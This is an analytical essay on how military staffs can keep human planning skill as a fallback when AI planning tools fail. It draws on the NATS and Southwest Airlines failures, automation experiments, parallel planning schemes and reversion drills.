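An officer who plans a fuel convoy has to look up how much the tankers weigh and how much each bridge can carry, and may discover that only the southern bridge is strong enough. An officer who approves an AI's route for the same convoy learns only the route. If shells then damage the southern bridge, the planner knows at once that the brigade's fuel is in danger, while the supervisor knows only that a bridge is damaged. Supervisors also have less to do, so they sensibly turn to other work and check on the operation less often.

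A 1995 experiment tested this on people navigating with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The researchers varied how much control people kept. When the program failed, people who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that these people had shifted from actively working out the answer to passively taking in information.

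A 2014 meta-analysis combined the results of 18 experiments, including that one. Each compared at least two degrees of automation in a task such as controlling air traffic or finding faults in a plant. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and calculated how closely the two orders matched. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

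| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The pattern was far from uniform. Only five of the nine experiments on failure found harm, and in two of the 11 on situation awareness, more automation went with better awareness. The 1995 experiment had one of the more striking results, a correlation of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

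The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in routine work and −0.90 after a failure. An AI that compiles running estimates is the first kind and an AI that proposes courses of action is the second, so the result suggests that officers should go on developing courses of action themselves. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, instead found that people doing a control task recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions.

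Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as subjects, and rankings do not measure the size of a loss. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. A headquarters is a complex workplace. The experiments still add to the evidence on skill decay. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade, so people can lose track of a process even while they still know how to run it. A staff that practises planning every month could still be lost when the AI fails if nobody has been following the current operation.

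### The UK flight-plan failure

Official documents from two civilian cases record what happened when people had to take over from an automated system in the middle of an operation. The first is the failure of the UK's flight-plan system on 28 August 2023, one of the busiest days of the year for passengers. NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, uses the system to turn airlines' flight plans into the data that controllers see on their screens. Because the system processes plans that other people made, the case shows how fast people can replace software in production work, but it shows nothing about their judgment.

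The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two places on its route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, had the same three-letter code. The software confused them, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup system ran the same software on the same plan and did the same. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds, at 08:32.

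Staff immediately began typing in flight plans by hand. The software handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times, but staff could manage only about 60, so entering one busy hour's plans would have taken them 12 or 13 hours. The control centre at Swanwick had only seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter complete plans.

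Controllers had some time because their own system always stored data for the next four hours of flights. But this data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height and route. NATS told the review that its staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours before it had to limit traffic. They concentrated on aircraft already in the air, which could not be delayed, and made most flights that had not departed wait. A military staff would likewise have to choose between repairing current operations and planning new ones.

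The equivalent of a holding order took effect two and a half hours after the failure. NATS formally contacted Eurocontrol, the body that manages traffic flow across Europe, at 10:43, and a limit of 360 flights an hour applied to British airspace from 11:00. That limit was too high, and it fell to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. It began to rise at 15:24, once engineers had repaired the system, and ended at 18:03, nine and a half hours after the failure.

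The human staff kept flying safe until the engineers fixed the machine, but they never restored normal service. They did very well on safety, as the review found no report of a safety incident resulting directly from the failure. Aviation News Online gives estimates of 300,000 passengers with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and another 300,000 with shorter delays.

Most of the delay in repairing the system was organisational. The engineer who could restart it was on call at home because it was a public holiday, and took an hour and a half to arrive. Staff waited more than four hours before calling the manufacturer, whose engineers estimate that they found the solution within 30 minutes. A headquarters that loses its AI should call the supplier when its staff start taking over from the AI, since different people do the two jobs.

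The review also considered a full human fallback. NATS calculated that it would need about 200 extra staff, around the clock for the seven busiest months of the year, to reach 80 per cent of the software's capacity. They would cost £10.75 million a year and make more errors than the software. The review panel accepted that this was not justified on grounds of cost or safety, though it wanted NATS to look for smaller improvements. The panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would have paid for themselves only if they could prevent a failure like this every seven to nine years. A military service might be willing to spend much more, because it could lose a division. Even so, these figures are a reason not to try to match an AI's output with people.

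### Southwest's crew schedules

Southwest Airlines lost control of its operation in December 2022, even though its software kept working. A severe winter storm shut down most of its flying in Denver and at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Crews normally work three-day sequences of flights, so each cancelled departure left later flights elsewhere without a crew.

Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, as it usually did before a storm, but the weather was worse than forecast and the airline had to cancel many more at short notice. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that schedulers could not record the changes fast enough. Without up-to-date crew records, the software could not find crews for the uncovered flights. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic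 schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports his account that once the system was behind, the airline had no way to catch up.

In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), the head of the pilots' union described how people then took over the scheduling. He was hardly neutral, since the union had warned about the scheduling system for years and blamed management for the collapse. By his account, schedulers had already built plans for the next day when new cancellations on 22 December made them start again. By Christmas Eve they were tracking crews by hand. Pilots phoned to report their locations but spent hours on hold, which kept the information from the schedulers. More than 350 pilots finished their assignments away from home and had to make their own way back.

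On 26 December the airline stopped trying to repair the schedule. It cancelled two-thirds of its flights for the next three days and used the time to move crews and aircraft to where it needed them. It flew the remaining third smoothly and returned to a full schedule on 30 December. That was six days after, by Watterson's account, a weather event had become a crew scheduling event. The US transport department's final count, as reported by ch-aviation, was 16,900 cancelled flights over 11 days and more than two million stranded passengers.

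The reset was crude because the airline did not know where its people were. According to Murray, it cancelled flights it believed had no crew, but almost all had a captain and a first officer assigned. It made 517 flights without passengers to reunite aircraft and crews, and on each day of the collapse between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots travelled as passengers. A division that halts everything because it can't tell which units are in trouble would similarly waste its strength.

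Neither testimony gives a rate for reassigning crews by hand, so the case does not allow a comparison like the UK's 60 plans an hour. It does show how a backlog builds up. In an invented example, 100 changes arrive each hour and people can handle 60, so they are 400 behind after ten hours. If the flow then drops to 40 an hour, they need another 20 hours to catch up. Part of that work will be useless by the time they reach it, because the flights will have left or the events will be over. Cutting the load in the first hour would have prevented the backlog.

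Southwest has since focused mainly on better automation. The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) records $112.4 million of spending on its operations centre, including software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. The airline ranked third of ten in punctuality and in completed flights over the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department credits the spending for the improvement, but rankings for ordinary months do not show how the airline would cope with another collapse. Watterson also described two changes that a headquarters could copy without new software: warnings when the operation approaches set limits, and extra staff who can help reschedule crews at the first sign of a backlog.

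### Leaving the staff less to decide

Both organisations regained control by doing far less. NATS held aircraft on the ground and Southwest cancelled flights. A division can cancel its own attack, but it can't stop the enemy from attacking, and an enemy who notices the confusion will probably press harder. The staff therefore has to cut its workload without assuming that the enemy will ease off.

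It can do this by deciding less itself, revising plans less often and attempting less. Suppose a division's AI made 96 changes a day to its units' orders, and its staff can prepare only 16. (These figures are invented too.) If brigade commanders decide everything that concerns only their own area, the number might fall to 48. If the staff then revises the remaining orders a third as often, it has 16 changes to prepare, which is its limit. Dropping a secondary attack that accounted for a quarter of those leaves 12, so the staff has some capacity for unexpected changes.

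Delegation is the quickest of these measures and also helps when the enemy is jamming the radio, since a brigade commander who knows the purpose of the operation can act without asking. But it moves the planning work to the brigade staffs, who may have lost the same AI and the same planning habits. After months of detailed orders from an AI, their commanders may also hesitate to act alone. The division still has to control whatever the brigades share, because if two brigades count on the same bridge or artillery, someone above them must decide who gets it.

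A slower tempo gives the staff time to check its plans, though it gives the enemy time as well. It suits a force on good defensive ground with plenty of supplies, but it can be fatal for one that has outrun its fuel.

Modest aims help most, because a simpler plan shortens several steps at once. In the example of the division whose staff had to rebuild its picture by radio, the staff sends a rough holding order at 06:00. It tells the leading brigade to halt on the nearest defensible ground and leaves exceptions to the brigade commander. The order arrives by 07:00, well before the first deadline. The staff still doesn't have the full situation or its list of irreversible actions until 15:00, but it now plans only to bring the brigade back over the river. If planning this takes four hours and the units need eight to prepare, the withdrawal can begin at 03:00 the next day, nine hours before the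 enemy reserve arrives. If the same staff had tried to resume the attack, with eight hours of planning and 16 for the units to prepare, the division would not have been ready until 15:00 that day, three hours after the reserve arrived.

The rough order is risky because some unit will stop in a bad place. The UK case suggests that this risk is worth accepting, because the first limit on flights came late and was too weak, and staff had to tighten it twice in two hours.

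### Would human planners lose anyway?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that a human fallback is pointless against an enemy whose AI is working. In DASH-3 the best tool was far faster than the crews, and more of its options were viable. On this view, training people to take over only delays defeat, and the money should go to making the AI harder to disable.

The objection is sound if the human staff has to win the campaign. But the staff may only need to hold the position or withdraw in good order until engineers restore the AI or a trustworthy replacement is running. The right comparison is then between a human plan and no usable plan. Both civilian cases support this. NATS kept every aircraft safe with a small fraction of its normal capacity, and Southwest ran a third of its flights without much trouble. But neither had an opponent, so they show only that people can run a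 reduced operation, which is the easier part of what a military staff would have to do.

The enemy's advantage also depends on how fast forces can move. An AI may produce a plan in a minute, but the enemy reserve in the example still has to drive to the bridges. The larger and slower the forces, the less a few hours of planning time matter, provided the defenders are already in good positions. The enemy may also have problems. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese procurement documents describe AI decision aids partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among officers, which would make Chinese headquarters good targets for deception.

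Holding and withdrawing are not easy, though. To withdraw under attack, a staff has to decide who leaves first, which roads each unit uses, who covers the rear and when that rear guard leaves. If two brigades reach the same bridge at the same hour, an orderly withdrawal can become a rout. An AI may also have deployed the force in a way that only an AI could sustain, with units far apart and supplies arriving just in time. By the time people take over, they may then be unable either to hold or to withdraw, unless the main plan was made with a takeover in mind.

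The time condition also rules out a human fallback in some kinds of fighting. When missiles are minutes away, *U* is shorter than any staff's planning time, and even the DASH-3 crews' 19 minutes would be too long. Defence against missiles this close needs a second automated system or a response that people have prepared in advance. A human staff is a realistic fallback for operations that take hours or days to go wrong, which include most of what divisions and corps do on land.

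Limited aims also make training more manageable. The staff needs to practise only taking stock of its forces, issuing a holding order, organising a defence and conducting a withdrawal. To match its AI in every kind of operation, it would need constant practice in all of them. Even with limited aims, it can start taking stock of its forces quickly only if some of its officers have been following the operation all along.

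## Human planning in parallel with the AI

In parallel planning, officers plan the same operation as the AI without first seeing its plan, although the headquarters normally carries out the AI's plan. This gives the officers practice and keeps them up to date with the operation, which they follow most closely when they have to plan it. The commander also gets a second plan to compare with the AI's. But parallel planning takes hours that the AI was meant to save, so a headquarters has to decide how much of its planning to do twice.

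### Ways to divide the work

A full second staff plans every cycle, from reading the order it receives to writing the one it would send out. Its officers practise every step and know the operation well enough to take over from the AI quickly. But the headquarters then needs as many planners as it would without AI, and few services will want to pay for both the planners and the AI.

Staffs can reduce the work by planning only a sample of cycles by hand. Officers still practise the whole process, though less often. Between these cycles they mostly supervise the AI and can lose track of the operation.

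Officers can also draft their own plan in every cycle before they see the AI's, analysing the mission and outlining one or two courses of action. The AI can work at the same time, so the headquarters only has to withhold the AI's plan for an hour or two, and the commander can open it early in an emergency. Drafting gives officers practice in deciding from scratch what the operation should look like, a skill that reviewers neglect. It gives less practice in detailed work such as timing the march of several battalions over one bridge.

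Finally, officers can design the whole operation and leave the AI to write the order. This is only loosely parallel planning, since there is one plan, but people still have to produce the ideas in it.

| Arrangement | Planning skill preserved | Knowledge of the current operation | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full second staff | All of it | Continuous | As much as planning without AI |
| Sample of cycles | All of it, if the samples are frequent enough | Lapses between samples | In proportion to the sample |
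| Human draft first | Analysing the mission and devising courses of action | Refreshed every cycle, in outline | A few hours each cycle |
| Human design, AI writes the order | Devising and comparing courses of action | Good, if officers still compile their own estimates | Most of the judgment, little of the writing |

The table is an inference from how staffs work, since nobody appears to have compared the four arrangements.

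Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute about a brigade staff that made its own plans and used AI to draft the orders. During an exercise at Fort Polk in Louisiana, their brigade's plans officer worked out courses of action at a map with the commander and the operations officer. Twelve hours into the planning cycle, he talked through the chosen plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The staff produced three brigade orders this way, each in about 23 hours. The officers say this is much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises, but they had no comparison group.

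The AI's drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented names for control measures, and march times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, and the three officers credit their training and discipline. Having made the plan themselves probably also helped, because someone who has just decided where the phase lines go will notice if two are swapped.

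But the brigade's AI also extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis. Officers learn the situation partly by doing that work, so the arrangement protected their skill at devising courses of action better than their skill at the reading and arithmetic behind them. One exercise can't show whether officers would keep their skill after years of working this way.

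*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how planners at US Forces Japan had language models produce several competing accounts of what their headquarters was for. Each account looked orderly but broke down in a different place, usually by treating one of the headquarters' roles as less important than it was. After studying these breakdowns, the planners advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme. Having several AI answers makes it harder to fixate on one, and looking for their faults is good practice in criticism. But because the AI goes first, the planners get little practice in producing a framework themselves.

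### Why the human plan goes stale

If nobody carries out a plan, it soon stops matching the real situation. In the earlier example of the two bridges, suppose the human planners want to feint in the north and cross in the south, while the AI proposes sending infantry over the river at night to take both bridges from behind. The commander chooses the AI's plan. By morning the infantry is on the far bank and the enemy has turned to face it. The human plan for the second day starts with tanks across the southern bridge, but they are still on the near side. The planners have to start again from the brigade's actual position, because editing the old plan won't fix this.

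The plan also goes out of date quickly as a backup for the current cycle. Suppose, with invented figures, that it depends on ten facts, such as the state of a road or the position of a battalion, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of changing in any hour, independently of the others. The chance that all ten still hold is 55 per cent after six hours, 9 per cent after a day and less than 0.1 per cent after three days. One wrong fact need not ruin the plan, but a commander who wanted to use it after three days would have to check nearly everything in it.

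A second staff must therefore restart from the real situation in every cycle, so its officers never face the consequences of their own decisions. They miss, for example, what a planner learns when their battalion runs out of fuel on the second day. But restarting is also good preparation for taking over from the AI, when the staff would have to begin from a situation the AI had created.

Running estimates last longer than plans, because the strength of a bridge or the fuel in a battalion's trucks matters whichever plan the commander chooses. Officers can carry the estimates over from one planning cycle to the next and correct them as reports come in.

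### What one cycle in five would cost

Suppose a headquarters plans in 72-hour cycles and does one cycle in five by hand. Five cycles take 15 days, so the staff makes a complete plan about twice a month. If 20 officers each need 12 hours for it, the plan takes 240 officer-hours. A full second staff would spend 1,200 officer-hours on the five cycles, so the sample costs a fifth as much. (The staffing figures are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on them.)

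If a headquarters made a plan by hand every 15 days, an officer would take part in nearly 50 over a two-year posting. Most headquarters don't keep up that pace in peacetime, and a 30-day campaign would include only two such plans. If three teams took turns, each officer would plan by hand only once every 45 days.

No one knows whether 15 days is often enough. The closest evidence comes from Volz's students, who worked by hand every two weeks and whose scores dropped at first, then held steady. Their task was a short calculation, so the result is only weak evidence that a similar interval could work for a staff.

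The scheme's main weakness is that officers can lose track of the operation during the 12 days between samples. The headquarters could reduce this risk by having four officers keep running estimates by hand, each for two and a half hours a day. This would add 150 officer-hours over the 15 days, bringing the total to 390, or about a third of the hours a full second staff would need. The headquarters would then have people who knew the current situation whenever the AI failed. This seems a better use of the extra hours than a second hand-made plan, given how much time the division in the takeover example lost rebuilding its picture of the situation over the radio.

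A staff that chooses which cycles to plan by hand will tend to pick quiet weeks, when it has spare time but little to learn. It could instead select one cycle at random from each block of five, drawing lots after the mission arrives. The gap between hand-made plans would then vary but never exceed 27 days.

### Does it help to decide first?

Parallel planning assumes that people think better if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, show why someone might want to require this. In three experiments, they gave a total of 1,372 people problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o during each problem, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, at random.

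In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about four times in five. They were also more confident than the people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Nobody told the participants in the first experiment which answers were wrong. In the third, where participants rated their confidence on each problem, they were about as sure of the chatbot's wrong answers as of its right ones. The experiments therefore don't support Washington Technology's claim that people followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

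These participants could consult the chatbot whenever they liked, so the experiments didn't test whether answering first helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask for the suggestion, and the researchers expected each requirement to make people think harder.

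| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions without lowering their overall accuracy. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three obstacles, so deciding first may work no better than a short wait. Even with an obstacle, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Some of those who decided first had presumably found the right ingredient and then abandoned it. A staff's draft therefore needs protecting once the officers see the AI's plan. For instance, they could submit the draft in writing beforehand and have to justify every later change.

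A later experiment, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, reports a similar result. People relied less on wrong advice when advice came late and only in some cases, but they also ignored correct advice more often. Officers who have spent two hours on a draft may likewise defend it against a better plan. They would still get the planning practice, but the operation could suffer, so someone other than the drafters should choose between the plans.

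The only one of these experiments with military participants used a task much simpler than planning. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets answered, saw advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, a cadet had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians of similar age and education. The civilians also answered before seeing the advice, so the difference reflects something about the cadets, perhaps their training, rather than the effect of answering first.

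The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the civilians. This figure probably overstates how stubborn the cadets were, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the count included those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

On balance, this research supports hiding the AI's answer at first, but the benefit could be modest and might come from any pause for thought. The tasks took seconds or minutes and had one right answer, whereas a river crossing takes hours to plan and may have several good solutions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined a large set of experiments on people working with AI and found that participants typically took part in a single session. Over months of use, a rule that makes people think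 at first could become a formality.

### Knowledge that only the humans have

A staff's own plan is most useful to the commander alongside the AI's if the staff know things that the AI doesn't. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to such knowledge in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received advice from an AI became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike, and they lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. In the simulation, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

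Making each officer more accurate can make the group less accurate. Suppose five officers independently judge whether the enemy will defend a town, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, because the officers who are right usually outvote those who are wrong. If all five instead follow an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, each officer improves by ten percentage points, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

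Fügener and colleagues found that giving each person different, personalised advice reduced the problem. The simplest equivalent in a headquarters is for two or three officers to write drafts separately, compare them with each other, and then compare them with the AI's. A related paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory, described in Washington Technology, argues that language models make their users' reasoning more uniform. A co-author told the magazine that this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

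In a more hopeful example from medicine, Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people often knew the correct diagnosis when an AI got it wrong, and that groups combining several people with several AIs were the most reliable. A military staff can hope for the same benefit only if both its information and its thinking are independent of the AI's.

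### The Army War College games

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that illustrate these problems among military planners. They call the evidence anecdotal.

In a wargame on 18 July, one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Its first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players realised this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." They adjusted late and nearly lost. Delaying access to the AI is evidently not enough, and the team might have done better with a finished plan of its own to compare with Donovan's.

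The other exercise, on 1 July, showed that human planners can miss the same thing as the AI. Student strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they had not just copied it. But neither they nor the AI considered Taiwan, because nothing in the scenario or the students' papers mentioned it. The instructor leading the exercise spotted the omission. When two plans agree because both omit the same thing, a commander who treats the agreement as proof will be worse off than one who has a single plan and doubts it.

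These games also bear on a dispute about how to organise a headquarters. Staffs have been divided into specialist sections since Napoleon's time. Wilcox and Metcalf cite *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report by Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer for the think tank CSIS, for the view that AI may have made this structure obsolete, but argue that the technology isn't ready to support a reorganisation. In experiments with officers from the Army's headquarters for North America, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember things over long periods. An AI agent would have to do all of this repeatedly without help.

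The reply is dated, since it rests on models from 2025 or earlier, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has moved on. But better models could make people more inclined to accept the first plan they see. There is also a reason to keep the staff sections however good the AI is. If agents replaced them, nobody would compile running estimates by hand, and a parallel plan would have to rely on the AI's picture of the battlefield.

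### Planners whose plans are never used

Officers who know that their plan won't be used have little reason to work hard on it. Nobody appears to have studied planners in this position, but experiments on AI advice offer some clues. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without pay or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Even with both, people got only 45.5 per cent of answers right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot.

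Officers who plan in parallel with the AI get no reward or feedback unless the headquarters arranges it. The commander could read their plan before the AI's and ask them to defend it, or use part of it in the final order. The headquarters could also test both plans against the same enemy in a wargame. The easiest feedback to get comes from the forecasts in the plan. If the officers write that the enemy reserve will need nine hours to reach the bridges and the AI's figure is six, events may show which was closer. A forecast of how the enemy will respond to a particular attack can't be checked if that attack never happens, but estimates of road speeds, fuel use and repair times usually can. Over some months, the headquarters would also build a record of where its officers outperform the AI.

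Some officers will still dislike the extra work. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them copying the AI's mistakes. Those designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, so the officers who most want to skip the draft could gain the least from writing it.

The pressure to drop parallel planning will grow once fighting starts. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that the demand for new targets rises as a force gets deeper into a conflict. Hours spent on plans nobody carries out would then be an obvious thing to cut. A commander who wants to keep parallel planning going should probably start with the smallest version that works, because officers are more likely to keep up a two-hour draft than a complete second plan.

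### Carrying out the weaker plan

The surest way to motivate human planners is to sometimes carry out their plan instead of the AI's. They would also see the consequences of their decisions, which they can't when the headquarters always uses the AI's plan. But if the AI's plans are better, the headquarters would be accepting a worse result in a real operation for the sake of practice.

The figures from the stopping calculation give an estimate of when it would be worthwhile to carry out a human plan occasionally. A sound AI's plan was 10 points better than the practised staff's, which was 20 points better than the unpractised staff's. If the headquarters carries out a human plan in one cycle in 20, it loses half a point per cycle on average. If this alone keeps the staff in practice, the headquarters gains 20 points in every cycle in which the AI is unavailable, so the gain exceeds the loss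 if the AI is unavailable in more than one cycle in 40. But officers also get practice from plans that they don't carry out. If carrying one out accounts for only a quarter of the benefit, the AI would have to be unavailable in more than one cycle in ten, or about once a month with 72-hour cycles.

Even when the total favours carrying out the weaker plan, the points partly represent lives. The soldiers who carry it out bear the risk, while the benefit goes to people in a later operation that may never happen. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a case where the armed forces have settled a similar question in favour of the machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer does the job better and manual corrections make a crash more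 likely. They remain responsible for the aircraft even though they don't have to fly the launch manually.

A launch is over in seconds, however, whereas a staff might have to replace its AI for days. It is also much easier to establish that the launch computer outperforms a human than that a planning system does. If the only evidence that a human plan is weaker comes from the AI's own simulation, the commander may have good reason to choose that plan as an ordinary command decision rather than as a sacrifice for training.

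In combat, it is hard to defend choosing a plan that the commander believes is worse. The choice is easier to justify when a mistake would waste time or fuel but put nobody in danger, as in moving a supply depot well behind the front. It may also be reasonable when nobody can say with confidence which of the two plans is better. Those cases would give a staff some experience of carrying out its own plans, but little of it under attack, so officers will have to get most of that experience in exercises.

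## Drills in planning without the AI

In a reversion drill, controllers take the AI away and the staff has to plan without it. Nobody's life depends on the result, so officers can carry out their own plan under simulated attack even if the AI's would have been better. The commander also learns how long the staff takes to plan without the AI and how good its plans are, which is hard to judge from its daily work with the AI.

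### Choosing what to drill

No staff has time to practise everything its AI does. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) proposes that the Army draw a "competence line" to sort tasks into those that should move to machines, those that people and machines should share, and those that soldiers must be able to do unaided. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers against it.

A staff can decide which tasks its officers should keep practicing by asking what would go wrong on the first day without the AI if nobody could do them. Losing the ability to format orders would leave units with badly formatted ones, but if nobody can estimate whether a battalion has enough fuel to come back over a river, the holding order may strand it. This test is more useful than giving all production work to the AI and keeping judgment for people, which would hand over the running estimates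 that keep officers familiar with the situation.

The table applies that test to a few tasks. The sorting is illustrative and is not Reid's.

| Task | Who does it when the AI works | What officers must manage unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting orders and map overlays | Machine | A short, plain order that units can follow |
| Fuel and march calculations | Machine | A rough figure, good enough to expose a wrong one |
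| Playing courses of action against the enemy | Shared | One course of action against the likeliest response |
| Taking stock of units and their current orders | Shared | All of it |
| Holding orders, defence and withdrawal | Shared | All of it, for a simple plan |

Almost every task has a part that officers need to be able to do without AI. Each of these parts needs a standard that a drill can test, such as estimating a battalion's fuel to within 10 per cent in 15 minutes.

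Reid leaves leaders and commanders to decide which skills their staffs must keep without AI, since they know what their units have to do. But an officer who arrives from a headquarters that chose different skills may lack one that the new headquarters depends on. A service could avoid this by setting a short common list of skills and letting commanders add to it.

### What to withdraw, and with how much warning

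Controllers can simulate each of the three ways of losing an AI. They can switch it off to simulate an outage, or simulate jamming by cutting the links to two of the five battalions and leaving the AI to plan from old positions. They can create distrust by leaving everything running and planting an error, such as a bridge rated for more weight than it can carry, without telling the staff that the exercise concerns the AI. The officers then have to notice the error, persuade the commander to stop using the AI and find the earlier orders that relied on it. In some exercises, controllers should plant nothing, or officers will learn to distrust the AI whenever they are being tested.

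Controllers can also withdraw only part of the system. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert to airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggests similar training for pilots, with different combinations of the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the display that guides their steering. A staff could lose its course-of-action tool in one drill and its automated estimates in another, so the commander could see which loss does more harm.

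The controllers have to enforce the withdrawal of the AI, because people who know they are being assessed have a reason to use whatever help remains. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General quotes a pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA, who said that most pilots in a graded test "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of an error. In a headquarters, the controllers would have to block any other AI system the officers can reach and any map or reporting application that depends on the AI.

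With a week's notice, officers will print maps, reread the manual and update their running estimates. That is useful practice, but evaluators then can't tell whether the officers had been keeping those estimates current. A 2013 NASA study, which the Office of Inspector General summarises, presented pilots with abnormal events both in the scripted form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. The researchers found that responses practised in training may not carry over well to real flights.

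A headquarters can announce teaching drills in advance and run tests without notice. If it needs to protect other work, it can announce a two-week period for a test and choose the day and hour at random. These drills should take place only in exercises, because switching off the AI without warning during a real operation would endanger the units that depend on it.

### How long a drill should last

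In the earlier takeover example, even the better-prepared staff needed 28 hours to get its brigades ready. An eight-hour drill would have ended halfway through the planning. A 36-hour drill would cover the whole sequence and the first hours of carrying out the plan, when the staff finds out what it got wrong.

A long drill also tests the night shift. A headquarters whose four good planners all work days could pass an eight-hour daytime drill and still be unable to plan without the AI at night.

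Officers should be tired for at least some drills. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues in a Modern War Institute article that the Army should study how leaders work with AI at its combat training centres, where they are short of sleep and under pressure. He suggests that a tired unit might make many more AI-related errors than a rested one, but he offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no results.

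### Why a clean start does not test a takeover

In many planning exercises, the staff starts with an order, an accurate map and a list of units waiting for instructions. Nobody is fighting, no convoy is on the road and no earlier order is in force. These exercises test whether the staff can plan, but they leave out most of what makes taking over from the AI difficult.

When a staff already knows the situation and has nothing to recall or halt, the steps of a takeover that come before the new plan take almost no time. The two staffs in the earlier example would therefore get the same score, because both needed eight hours to make the plan.

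| Drill | Staff with its own running estimates | Staff that must rebuild the picture by radio |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start: plan complete | After 8 hours | After 8 hours |
| Takeover start: holding order delivered | After 4 hours | After 10 hours |
| Takeover start: plan complete | After 12 hours | After 18 hours |
| Leading brigade halts before it runs too short of fuel (7 hours) | Yes | No |

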